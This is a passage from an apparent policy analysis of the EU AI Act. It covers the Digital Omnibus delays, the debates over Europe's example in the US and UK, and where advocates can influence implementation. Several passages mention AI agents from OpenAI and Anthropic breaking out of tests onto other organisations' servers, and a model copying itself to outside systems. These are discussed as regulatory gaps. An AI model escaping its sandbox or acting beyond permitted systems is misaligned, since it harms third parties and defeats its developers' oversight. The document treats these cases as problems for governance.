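| Amend the law | The Commission proposes, Parliament and the Council decide | High, because drafts and votes are public |
| Postpone its start | The same three institutions | High, though a new date attracts less attention than a deleted duty |
| Leave standards unfinished | The Commission, by not requesting them, or standards bodies, by missing deadlines | Low, because technical committees do the work |
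| Issue narrow guidance | The Commission | Medium, because the text is public but few people notice what it leaves out |
| Accept a weak code | The Commission and the experts it appoints, often under pressure from companies | Medium, because drafts of the Code of Practice were public but late meetings with companies were not |
| Hold back enforcement | The Commission, through the AI Office | Very low, because nobody announces a case they decided not to open |

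Amending or postponing a law takes a majority in Parliament and broad support among member governments. The Commission can act alone to delay or weaken a law in most of the other ways.

The Commission can also change parts of the Act, including the threshold for systemic risk, through delegated acts. These are secondary laws that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations (the figure in California's law), ten thousand chips of the kind described earlier would reach it after about 116 days instead of twelve. As Silicon Continent points out, the Commission could suspend large parts of the Act just by reclassifying what counts as high or systemic risk.

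### The competitiveness argument

The Omnibus grew out of a wider campaign to make European companies more competitive. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on the subject at von der Leyen's request. According to the extracts in Collison's *Draghi on Europe*, no EU company worth more than €100 billion had been founded from scratch in the previous fifty years, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion had.

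Draghi partly blamed regulation. The EU had around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Complying with these laws is hardest for small firms, so Draghi concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to do so. Draghi also criticised unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

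The report's example of an overcautious law was the AI Act's extra duties on general-purpose models above the compute threshold. A year later, in a speech on 16 September 2025, Draghi instead asked the EU to pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks. He was milder about general-purpose models, saying that codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines "have clarified responsibilities" (Markeviciute, 2025, *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*).

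Draghi's evidence was stronger for privacy law than for the AI Act. He cited research showing that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American firms. Nobody could measure the cost of the AI Act's high-risk rules in the same way, because they didn't apply yet.

He also wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by their real-world capabilities and "demonstrated risks". That works for common harms, which regulators can observe and correct, but if they wait for a catastrophe to demonstrate the danger, they will act too late. Testing capabilities before release, which the Code already requires, would avoid this problem.

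### Late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver harmonised standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished.

A law still applies when its standards are missing. A company can decide for itself what a requirement such as "robustness" means, but it risks building a product that a regulator later rejects. That risk gave companies a reasonable argument for delay. Slow work in a technical committee, deliberate or not, can therefore help postpone a law that Parliament and the Council have already passed.

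Several governments made the same argument in 2025. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, called the rules "confusing" without common standards and became the first EU leader to ask for a formal pause. Spain's digital minister preferred to "synchronise" the deadlines. But governments were partly asking for relief from their own delays, because some member states had failed to appoint the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

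Anda Bologa of CEPA thought a delay of 12 to 24 months was most likely for both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. She was right about the high-risk rules, but the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.

### The proposal and the reaction to it

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the high-risk duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI, or register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk.

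The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the changes would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this would come from dropping the staff training duty. The total is less than €1 a year for each EU resident, tiny compared with the gap Draghi described. The estimate excludes any gain from faster innovation and any harm from delayed protection.

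Industry groups mostly welcomed the proposal and asked for further changes. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed start dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Telecoms companies wanted a full year to comply after the standards were ready. Small companies answering the Commission's consultation had mainly asked for guidance and support, not changes to the law.

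Civil society groups and trade unions opposed reopening the Act at all. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl called the Commission's wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed ending registration. No one whose position Niestadt summarises asked for weaker duties on frontier models, so the argument was mostly about other parts of the Act.

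The Council agreed on its position on 13 March 2026. It chose fixed dates, brought back registration in a simpler form and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament's committees backed a similar position five days later, by 101 votes to 9. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the two sides expected a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. They needed a deal before 2 August, when the original high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

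### What the final law changed

Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. These dates come from the Official Journal, the EU's legal record, which published the text as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which the Official Journal does not support.

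| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Mainly under the AI Act | Mainly under the machinery law, with similar requirements due by August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
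| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No change |

The delay will have lasting effects for some products. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its provider later changes its design significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply, although it would have had to under the original dates. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

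The new ban shows that reopening a law can also strengthen it. It covers systems designed to make the forbidden images, as well as systems that could foreseeably produce them and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal but became law eight months later.

The AI Office also gained power. It now supervises most products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. These powers cover products, not the underlying models, but the Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, so inspecting a chatbot might help it investigate the model. The Commission estimated that the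 Office's new tasks would need 53 staff, 38 of them new, which matches the size of the monitoring team announced in the summer.

One small change does affect frontier developers. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. It now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This makes little legal difference, but formal approval might have made it harder for a company such as Meta to dismiss the Code. If the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, the Commission can still write common rules.

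### Too little or too much?

Some critics think the Omnibus barely changed anything. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and that the EU has only bought itself time. In September 2025, Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's original draft, had wanted the EU to stop the Act and undo what already applied, or to change it substantially.

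Silicon Continent argues that such reforms are rare because the EU has a small budget, so its officials and politicians make their careers by passing laws, and repealing one would mean admitting a mistake. The article also complained that nobody in Brussels felt any urgency about fixing the Act. The Commission proposed changes in the Omnibus within two months, which counts against that complaint, but it left most of the Act's substance alone, which is consistent with the article's explanation.

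Others think the EU gave away too much. The consumer organisation BEUC said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes, and Amnesty International warned that people would have even less protection against harmful AI. The final law met some of these objections by keeping registration and a weaker duty on staff knowledge, but not the objection to the delay.

Critics who wanted deeper reform are right that a delay does not make a rule clearer or cheaper to follow. Those who wanted no delay have good reason to fear another one, because with only one standard ready by October 2026, companies could make the same argument for delay in 2027.

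### The AI Liability Directive

Stopping a proposal is much easier than changing a law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. Without such help, a victim may have to explain how a model works when only its developer has the records.

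In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, objected, but the Commission did not need a vote to withdraw it and did so that October.

A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets victims claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data without proving fault. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. The withdrawal removed a source of pressure on frontier developers, since victims could have sued them even if the AI Office did nothing.

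### American pressure

The US government has opposed European digital rules in speeches, letters and trade talks. On 11 February 2025, the same day the Commission announced the withdrawal of the liability directive, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the reason and said the aim was competitiveness. The timing is weak evidence of American influence, because the announcement was part of an annual work programme that the Commission had prepared in advance.

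The clearest concession was on telecoms. According to Markeviciute, the 2025 EU-US trade deal restricts network fees, which large internet companies would have paid to telecoms operators.

There is much less evidence that pressure changed the AI Act. The US mission to the EU opposed the Code of Practice, but the Commission published it anyway. The Omnibus was probably not mainly a favour to Washington, because it did not relax the duties on frontier developers, most of which are American. It delayed rules that also burden many European manufacturers, and it gave the AI Office more power over American companies' products. American companies that sell high-risk systems did benefit from the delay.

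The United States may have had more influence by example than by threats. CEPA raises the possibility of a "Washington effect", in which American deregulation makes European leaders afraid of falling behind. Threats could also make officials slower to open a case or more willing to settle one, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

### Are the frontier duties next?

The frontier duties may have survived partly because they affect few European companies. American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, according to Silicon Continent. European industry therefore had little to gain from attacking these duties. But the small number of companies affected is not a sufficient explanation, because France, Germany and Italy fought hard for just two start-ups in 2023. By 2025 one of the two, Mistral, had signed the Code.

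Another explanation, that the risks became obvious in 2026, is less convincing because the Commission had already left the duties alone in its November 2025 proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their agents' break-ins only after Parliament and the Council had voted. Earlier news about models' hacking abilities may have discouraged late amendments, but it cannot explain the proposal.

The Code probably mattered more. Officials justified delaying the high-risk rules by saying that companies lacked the tools to comply. Developers of general-purpose models had such a tool in the Code, most of the leading ones had signed it, and their duties already applied. Even Draghi accepted that the Code had made responsibilities clearer. Its drafters may therefore have helped protect the Act itself.

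This protection may not last. The Commission called the Omnibus a first step, to be followed by a "fitness check" of all the EU's digital laws. Critics could use that review to revive Draghi's 2024 criticism of the compute threshold, and even Mazzini, who helped write the Act, has wanted to undo rules already in force. A postponement would also weaken these duties more than it weakened the high-risk rules, because developers replace their best models within months. During a 16-month delay, they could release several generations of models without being bound by the duties.

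An open attempt to weaken Article 55 nevertheless looks unlikely while the Commission is reportedly preparing proceedings against two frontier developers. Quieter methods are a greater danger. Well before the break-ins, companies had asked for guidance on the Act's research exemptions, and the Commission promised in its proposal to prioritise it. If that guidance treated every failed test as exempt research, the Commission would give up much of its case against OpenAI and Anthropic without changing the law. The guidance could instead strengthen the Act by excluding from the exemptions any agents that escape onto other people's systems.

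## The AI Act as a warning example in American and British debates

A European law can also discourage other countries from passing similar laws. If politicians in Washington or London come to regard the AI Act as a mistake, they may reject a frontier safety law that they would otherwise have passed. The five-link chain does not account for this risk.

### How a foreign law can damage a cause at home

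Legislators vote on more bills than they can study, so they rely on comparisons. An opponent who calls a bill European reminds them of what they dislike about Europe's rules, from cookie banners to large fines, even if the bill contains nothing similar. The sponsor then has to spend time explaining the differences, and may drop a useful provision only because the EU has it too. Companies that have complied in Europe can also cite what it cost them, which they could not do for an untried law.

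A foreign law can also help advocates of similar rules at home. A company that already tests its models for the European market loses less from an American law that requires the same tests, and the bill's sponsor can point out that the company still sells in Europe.

Suppose an EU rule would be worth B to people outside Europe if it spread, and has a chance p of spreading. Suppose it also lowers the chance of a domestic law worth L by an amount d. Its net value outside Europe is then

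N = pB − dL

If the EU rule has a 20% chance of spreading, and the domestic law is worth five times as much because a local regulator can enforce it, a fall of only four percentage points in the chance of the domestic law cancels the whole gain. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a mild backlash would matter. The backlash only counts, however, if it changes the minds of people who might have voted either way. If every politician who cites Europe would have opposed the bill anyway, d is zero.

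### California in 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safe development of the most advanced AI models. In late August 2024, the legislature passed it with bipartisan support, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted Congress had not managed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Some opponents of SB 1047 used the AI Act against the bill. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, in *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a brief for the European think tank ECIPE, argued that the Act reflects needs peculiar to the EU and does not suit other places. They thought one motive behind the Act was to slow AI development worldwide so that Europe could catch up. They also warned that SB 1047 might mislead the public into thinking that AI was already under effective control.

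The most prominent opponents argued more simply that the bill could stifle innovation. They included Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety supported it. The lobbying was so intense that Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system" (quoted in *California’s AI Act Vetoed*, a column in Communications of the ACM).

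Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't suggest that he wanted to avoid resembling Europe. He complained that the bill lacked empirical analysis and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. He also thought that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security. The National Law Review's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Act* took his message as a hint that California might do better to move closer to the EU's approach. If that reading is right, the AI Act counted against SB 1047 as a better model rather than as a warning.

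### From Paris to Congress

The comparison became much more hostile in 2025. In his speech in Paris on 11 February, Vice President Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as online censorship. He added that some small firms had blocked European users to avoid compliance costs.

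Vance singled out two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, according to The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation*. CBS News pointed out that the EU had found Musk's platform X in breach of the Digital Services Act the previous July. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would not take effect for almost six months.

Within a day, others had turned Vance's complaint about content moderation and privacy into a verdict on AI safety and a reason to distrust rules against catastrophe. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of "European-style" precaution. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open,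 Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, took it to mean that Europe should give up its "regressive overemphasis on AI safety", although Vance had said he was not dismissing all safety concerns.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the committee's chair, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, contrasted American entrepreneurial freedom with "the command and control policies of Europe" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He said that President Biden had tried to align American policy with the EU's, and that Biden's executive order on AI had then inspired similar efforts in state legislatures. Cruz promised a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation". The trade association NetChoice praised the committee and urged the country not to mirror Europe's "heavy-handed regulatory approach".

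But Cruz could also make the case without naming Europe. When he released his legislative framework that September, he argued against a "patchwork" of state rules and warned repeatedly that China might win the AI race. In his prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity* (2025), he mentioned foreign governments that try to censor Americans but never named Europe.

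### Three complaints under one name

People who hold up the AI Act as a warning usually have one of three complaints in mind, and often run them together.

| Complaint | What it concerns | Bearing on a frontier safety law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The high-risk rules are too burdensome | Uses of AI such as hiring and exams | Slight, because a legislature can pass frontier duties without them |
| Europe has no leading AI companies | The European economy as a whole | Depends on whether safety duties caused the lag |
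| The duties on frontier models cost too much | Articles 53 and 55 and the Code of Practice | Direct |

The complaint about high-risk rules has the most concrete examples. The Silicon Continent article reports that an American entrepreneur planned to keep his teaching software, which tailors lessons to each child, out of Europe because it would soon be illegal there. The Act treats systems that evaluate learning as high-risk. He was partly wrong, since a high-risk system is legal if it meets the requirements, and the ban covers only a feature that infers pupils' emotions. But the requirements are extensive, and a small company may reasonably decide that Europe isn't worth the trouble. Critics can also quote Mazzini, who now doubts whether governments should regulate AI technology at all.

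Bolt (2026) makes the second complaint in his headline, *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry*, which is a slight exaggeration. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published a day earlier by the think tank ITIF, lists 12 developers likely to have trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold, of which one is European and seven are American.

Nagrath gives the fullest version of the industry's case. American companies bear most of the cost of complying with the Act because they supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe, and their chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Chinese chatbots receive 0.03% of that traffic, so their developers avoid most of this cost and can spend the money on research or on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

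She also objects that the EU calculates fines on worldwide turnover, which exposes income from unrelated businesses. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and it projected about $13 billion a year from AI. The Act's highest rate, 7% of turnover, applies to banned practices such as social scoring, and a fine at that rate could approach $20 billion, more than Microsoft's AI revenue. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, the limit is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, roughly two thirds of the AI revenue, though an actual fine would probably be far smaller.

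The argument about China is weaker than it looks, because the Act puts the same duties on a Chinese company that sells in Europe. American companies face higher costs because they have been more successful there. A company that earns nothing in Europe avoids the cost of compliance but also gives up the revenue. By September 2026, when Nagrath wrote, the EU had already postponed the high-risk duties, which she counts among the heaviest burdens.

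Her article says much less about the third complaint, which matters most here. It mentions that models with systemic risk face stricter obligations but does not estimate what these cost. The general-purpose duties it describes concern documentation, copyright and training data, and none is aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe. Silicon Continent's objection to the general-purpose chapter is that hundreds of pages of guidelines, codes and templates add ambiguity, which is also a separate issue from catastrophe-related duties.

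A fourth grievance appeared in August 2026, when Claude users learned that Anthropic was adding a watermark to the model's text, a statistical pattern in its choice of words that software can detect. Many were angry, and some blamed the AI Act. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that the Act was aimed at a threat that had never really materialised, but also that Anthropic's compliance looked broader than the law required. He noted that Google had apparently been doing something similar already. The episode concerned the labelling of AI-generated content, so it is not evidence about the cost of safety duties. It does show a risk of the Brussels effect, which is that more people notice a European rule when a company applies it more widely, and some of them will resent the EU for it.

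### Did regulation cause Europe's lag?

Cruz told the Senate that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He said European firms receive only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of what American firms get, and blamed European regulation. But in the same statement he attributed virtually all of America's extra growth to technology and to cheap oil and gas from shale. Shale production has nothing to do with AI rules, and America's much faster population growth also contributed to the gap.

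The AI Act came too late to explain most of the gap. The often-quoted count of 40 American foundation models to three European ones is for 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. According to Nagrath, 70% of all foundation models since 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the Act, have come from the United States. Investors may have held back because they expected strict rules, but that cannot explain a lead American companies had before anyone drafted the rules.

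The GDPR is a more plausible cause. It has applied since 2018, and Draghi cited research finding that it had raised European firms' data costs. Silicon Continent also cites research that found harm to start-up funding. Regulation in the broad sense therefore probably contributed. But a frontier safety law would not limit the collection of personal data, so its opponents need evidence about safety duties to show that it would have the same effect.

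Capital and energy are at least as plausible as causes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same Senate hearing that his company was spending more than $80 billion that financial year on AI infrastructure, over half of it in the United States. To stay ahead, he said, America needed a better electricity grid, publicly funded research, access to government data and half a million new electricians over the next decade. He raised regulation mainly in the form of slow federal permits for power lines and other energy projects. Microsoft stood to benefit from these requests, but they suggest that safety rules were not the main constraint on building AI. Even Bolt's article blames strict data-centre rules as well as the AI Act.

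Europe's divided market also matters. Silicon Continent complains that the Act leaves much of its enforcement to authorities in 27 member states, sometimes several in each. The criticism is fair, but it is a reason to make rules more uniform, whereas the American campaign wants fewer rules. It also applies much less to frontier developers, because the Commission supervises their models directly.

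President Macron of France has raised a different worry, cited in Parekh's *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), that Europe could end up with the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate, because all the AI champions are American or Chinese. This is a reasonable economic complaint, but it fails as an argument against the Brussels effect because Europe's influence comes from its customers. Nagrath's objection is that the EU regulates American champions too well. The lack of European champions may still weaken the EU over time, by leaving its regulators with fewer experts and making its politicians more afraid of being cut off.

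### Britain

British ministers have mostly given reasons for delay that would apply to any early AI law. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI to existing regulators and warned that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation. The AI Act was still a draft, so the white paper could not have been responding to its effects. In January 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would go its own way and would test and understand AI before regulating it. Britain could do this because it was outside the EU, and a separate approach was also politically attractive.

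Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That is close to the AI Act's chapter on systemic risk without the high-risk rules. Britain had not passed such a law by December 2026. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the meantime, wants countries to agree on international principles, the proposed Manchester Compact, before Britain passes a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

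Several explanations fit this order of events. Ministers may have feared the AI Act's reputation, but they may also have wanted American investment or not treated the bill as urgent. A British MP who worked on AI policy gave the New York Times a more mundane reason, quoted by Parekh, that governments think in years rather than weeks or months. The ministers' stated reasons don't show that Britain would have a frontier law by now if the EU had never passed one.

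### Did the example change any outcome?

The best evidence of a backlash would be a legislator who was ready to support a frontier bill but turned against it because of Europe. There is no such example in the SB 1047 debate or the speeches of 2025. Vance and Cruz already opposed strict regulation, and companies had lobbied against duties on their models long before they could cite the AI Act's results.

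California offers a rough before-and-after test, which suggests that the European example was not decisive. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Over the following year, Vance gave his speech, Cruz held his hearing and the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, yet Newsom signed a frontier safety law in September 2025. New York and Illinois had passed their own by July 2026. The new California law was milder than SB 1047, so opponents did win something, but the veto and the companies' lobbying explain that well enough.

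State bills that resembled the EU's high-risk rules had more trouble. Virginia's governor vetoed one in March 2025, and Colorado postponed the law it had passed the year before. This pattern is consistent with a backlash against the high-risk part of the AI Act, but it would also be expected without any backlash, because rules on hiring and lending affect thousands of businesses that can complain, while frontier laws affect a few developers.

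Sponsors of state AI bills may have avoided trouble by distancing them from the AI Act. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, described it as a light-touch measure, the same phrase Cruz uses for the American alternative to Europe. After the veto, he called it a missed opportunity for California to lead on innovative technology regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times, which presents the bill as a Californian invention. The state laws that passed later concentrate on catastrophic risk and leave out most of what critics dislike in the AI Act. If sponsors designed them that way to avoid the comparison, the Act did influence American law, mainly by making it narrower. People whose main concern is catastrophe may lose little or nothing from this.

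Politicians who attack AI safety rules as European seem to dislike regulation more than voters do. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In a more recent New York Times poll, which Parekh cites, 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centres that AI needs. Neither poll had a question about the EU, and people often support rules in general more than any particular bill.

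A backlash could have done the most damage in Congress. In April 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later it was stalled along with dozens of others, Parekh reports. But President Trump opposed regulation on the grounds that it would hurt innovation and help China, and he had called AI safety risks a hoax. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes him as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. If he opposed all control of AI, he did not need the European example to oppose a particular kind.

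Accidents appear to have moved opinion in Washington more than Europe's example did. In August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents, Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models.

The phrase "cautionary tale" can be understood in two ways. The New York Times applied it to the AI Act on 27 September 2026, in an article based on more than 20 interviews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the article as reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the law, that the EU had delayed key high-risk rules, that the AI Office lacked staff and money, and that OpenAI's escaped models fell into a murky area of the Act. A legislator who drew the lesson from that evidence would want a faster law with a better-funded regulator, but one who had only heard the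 phrase might conclude that it is better not to regulate.

### Is a stable law an advantage?

In 2026 European officials began to answer the criticism more confidently. At a conference reported in the same newsletter, Henna Virkkunen argued that the right kind of regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund, thinks Europe's approach will hold up best over time because it gives governments tools to address the dangers that AI companies themselves describe.

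A related argument is that the AI Act gives developers more stability than American policy does. A company subject to the Act can read its duties years in advance and go to court if the Commission misapplies them. In the United States, a developer faces laws that differ by state, a president who has tried to stop those laws, and sudden decisions such as the export directive of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier may value predictable rules more than light ones.

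The EU's record only partly supports the argument that the Act offers stable rules. The EU postponed the high-risk duties a few days before they were due to start, most of the standards are unfinished, and nobody yet knows whether the research exemption covers a test that goes wrong. The frontier duties have been more stable, since they began on the announced date and the Omnibus barely changed them. Stability is therefore a stronger argument for copying those duties than for copying the whole Act, though it would be a much weaker one if the EU reopened them in its next review.

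American politics may soon provide a better test. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. Developers that already write safety documents for the AI Office would have good reason to ask Congress to accept those documents too. Opponents could then accurately call the bill European, and undecided members' votes would show how much that label matters.

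## Where advocates can still influence the AI Act's implementation

Much of what the AI Act will require of frontier developers depends on decisions the Commission has yet to make, most of which need no vote in Parliament. The table ranks the openings for outside groups by a judgement of how much each could change what developers do.

| Opening | Who decides, and under which article | When | Possible effect |
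| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance on research, internal use and incidents | The Commission, Article 96 | At any time | Very large |
| The AI Office's budget and hiring | Governments and Parliament, through the EU budget | The 2028–2034 budget is under negotiation | Large |
| Revision of the Code of Practice | The AI Office and the companies that sign, Article 56 | No fixed date | Large, but only for signatories |
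| Whistleblower reports and complaints | The AI Office, Articles 85, 87 and 89 | Always open | Large if the evidence is good |
| Scientific Panel alerts | The panel, then the AI Office, Article 90 | Always open | Large in a few cases |
| Court cases | The Court of Justice | After the first disputed decision | Large but slow |
| Scheduled reviews | The Commission, Article 112 | 2028 and 2029 | Large, for better or worse |
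| Compute threshold and designation | The Commission, Articles 51 and 52 | At any time | Small, mostly defensive |
| Standards for general-purpose models | The Commission, Article 40 | After a request, which has not come | Small before about 2030 |
| The Advisory Forum | Its members advise the Commission, Article 67 | Regular meetings | Small |

The guidance and the budget are also the most urgent, because both will be hard to change once final. The Code is more urgent than the reviews, because the AI Office could start revising it with little notice.

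### Guidance on research, internal use and incidents

Under Article 96, the Commission writes guidelines on how to apply the Act. The Act sets no date for the promised guidance on the research exemptions. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission would struggle to fine a company for conduct that its own guidelines allow. Lenient guidance could therefore protect developers for years.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Advocates can hold the Commission to that claim, because it is hard to reconcile with guidelines that leave out escaped agents.

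The most useful thing a small group can supply is a set of realistic cases with proposed answers:

- An agent breaks out of a sealed test and enters another company's server.
- An agent does the same because the developer forgot to cut its internet connection.
- Staff use an unreleased agent every day for six months to write training code.

One rule could cover both break-ins by ending the exemption when a model acts on a system that the developer neither owns nor has permission to use. It would not cover the six months of internal use, because the model never leaves the company's own computers. To cover that, the guidelines would have to explain when internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers are already calling for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe.

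The incident reporting rules have a similar gap. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that developers had to report an event like the attack on Hugging Face but may not have to report similar events in future. An agent that escapes and reads some files but damages nothing could easily fall outside the definition. The Code covers more, including a model copying itself to outside systems, but it does not bind Meta. The Commission could partly close the gap by stating that unauthorised control of another organisation's computers is serious harm to property.

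Incident reports also reach fewer people than one might expect. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", Stan reported. Advocates could ask the Office to publish short incident summaries that leave out trade secrets.

### Money and people

The EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time, which requires unanimous agreement from national governments and Parliament's consent. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 leaders in science, technology and business, warns that whatever the next budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". That is too strong, because annual budgets can shift money within the limits, but adding a new item is much easier now than it will be later.

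Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. They included Benifei, Lagodinsky and Voss, who disagree on many other issues. More resources for the Office may be the easiest request for advocates to win, because it has support across political groups and does not require amending the Act.

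Hiring more staff would also be cheap. Meeting Pour Demain's target of 160 people for general-purpose models would take about 120 more hires. If each cost €150,000 a year, which is only a guess for a technical specialist, the total would be €18 million a year, about a sixth of what the technology industry spent on EU lobbying in 2023. Outside groups can supply cost estimates and encourage engineers to apply. They should probably recruit from outside their own networks, given the complaint that the safety unit already hires too heavily from effective altruism.

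Officials need access to models as well as money to test them. Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to Stan. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, and people who have evaluated models professionally could tell it what access they needed and did not get.

### Revising the Code of Practice

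Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice where appropriate. Advocates could propose new wording for the Code's weakest parts. The new wording could set a minimum standard for the risk tiers that companies now define for themselves, require companies to plan for attacks by foreign intelligence services, and allow fewer exceptions to outside evaluation.

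The Code is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the new version can refuse to sign it. If a tougher Code drove away three of the leading developers, the AI Office would lose a common standard for the companies it most needs to compare. The best demands for advocates to make are therefore those that at least one leading developer already meets, because a rival can hardly call them impossible.

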